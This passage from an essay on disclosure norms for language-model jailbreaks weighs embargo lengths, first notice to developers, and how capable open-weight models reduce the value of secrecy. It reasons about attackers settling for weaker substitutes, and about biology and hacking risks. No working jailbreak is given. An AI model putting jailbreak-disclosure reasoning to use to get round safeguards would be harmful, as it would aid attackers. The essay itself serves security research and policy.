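This weakens the case for elaborate secrecy about minor jailbreaks. It also explains why blocking a jailbreak can help even when open models exist. An attacker who loses access to the best closed model has to settle for the best open one they can find, afford and operate. A government may be able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, while a teenager with a gaming computer may have to use a model about a year behind. The fix helps only to the extent that the closed model is better than the substitute, so it may do almost nothing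 against the government and a lot against the teenager.

The argument about easy routes is least reassuring when applied to rare attackers with unusual aims. A gang that wants money can choose among thousands of companies with unpatched software, but a group that wants a biological weapon has few easy routes and may be willing to spend months on a difficult one.

### Which disclosure norms survive

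Cheap copying changes little for a closed model that no open model has matched. Only the developer can fix a jailbreak for everybody, so it should still hear first, and an embargo of a few weeks still gives it time to work on a fix. But secrecy without an end date is no longer justified, at least for jailbreaks that help with hacking. A secrecy agreement could let the researcher who found the jailbreak describe the technique once an independent tester finds an open model that can do the same work, unless the technique still works on a more capable model. On current evidence, a tester would usually find such an open model within about seven months of the closed model's release.

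For open-weight models, it makes sense for researchers to have a duty to tell the developer first if the weights haven't been released. After release, that duty still makes sense for prompt injections and for jailbreaks of hosted services, but for other jailbreaks, telling the developer first is a courtesy. The obligation to warn people outside the system gets stronger after release, because nobody can withdraw the model. If the model finds flaws in a company's software, that company should get the private report and the embargo that the model's developer would otherwise have received.

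Dangerous outputs should always stay confidential, because instructions for growing a pathogen are no safer when they come from a model that anyone can download.

Deciding how to disclose a jailbreak is hardest when an open model has matched the closed one it affects. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a new jailbreak that unlocked its hacking abilities would now give attackers roughly what AISI's tests suggest they can get from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The jailbreak would therefore score lower on Anthropic's severity scale than it would have in June, and a long embargo would be hard to defend. The finder should still tell Anthropic first, because Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model and the same jailbreak may work on a newer one. A hosted chatbot is also much easier for an unskilled attacker to use than a huge model they would have to run themselves.

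The best open models may not match Fable 5 outside hacking, either. In its July comparison, AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, and Anthropic's own tests suggested that Fable 5 poses a serious danger in biology. Until someone has compared the models on biology, anyone who finds a biology jailbreak should treat Fable 5 as unmatched in that field.
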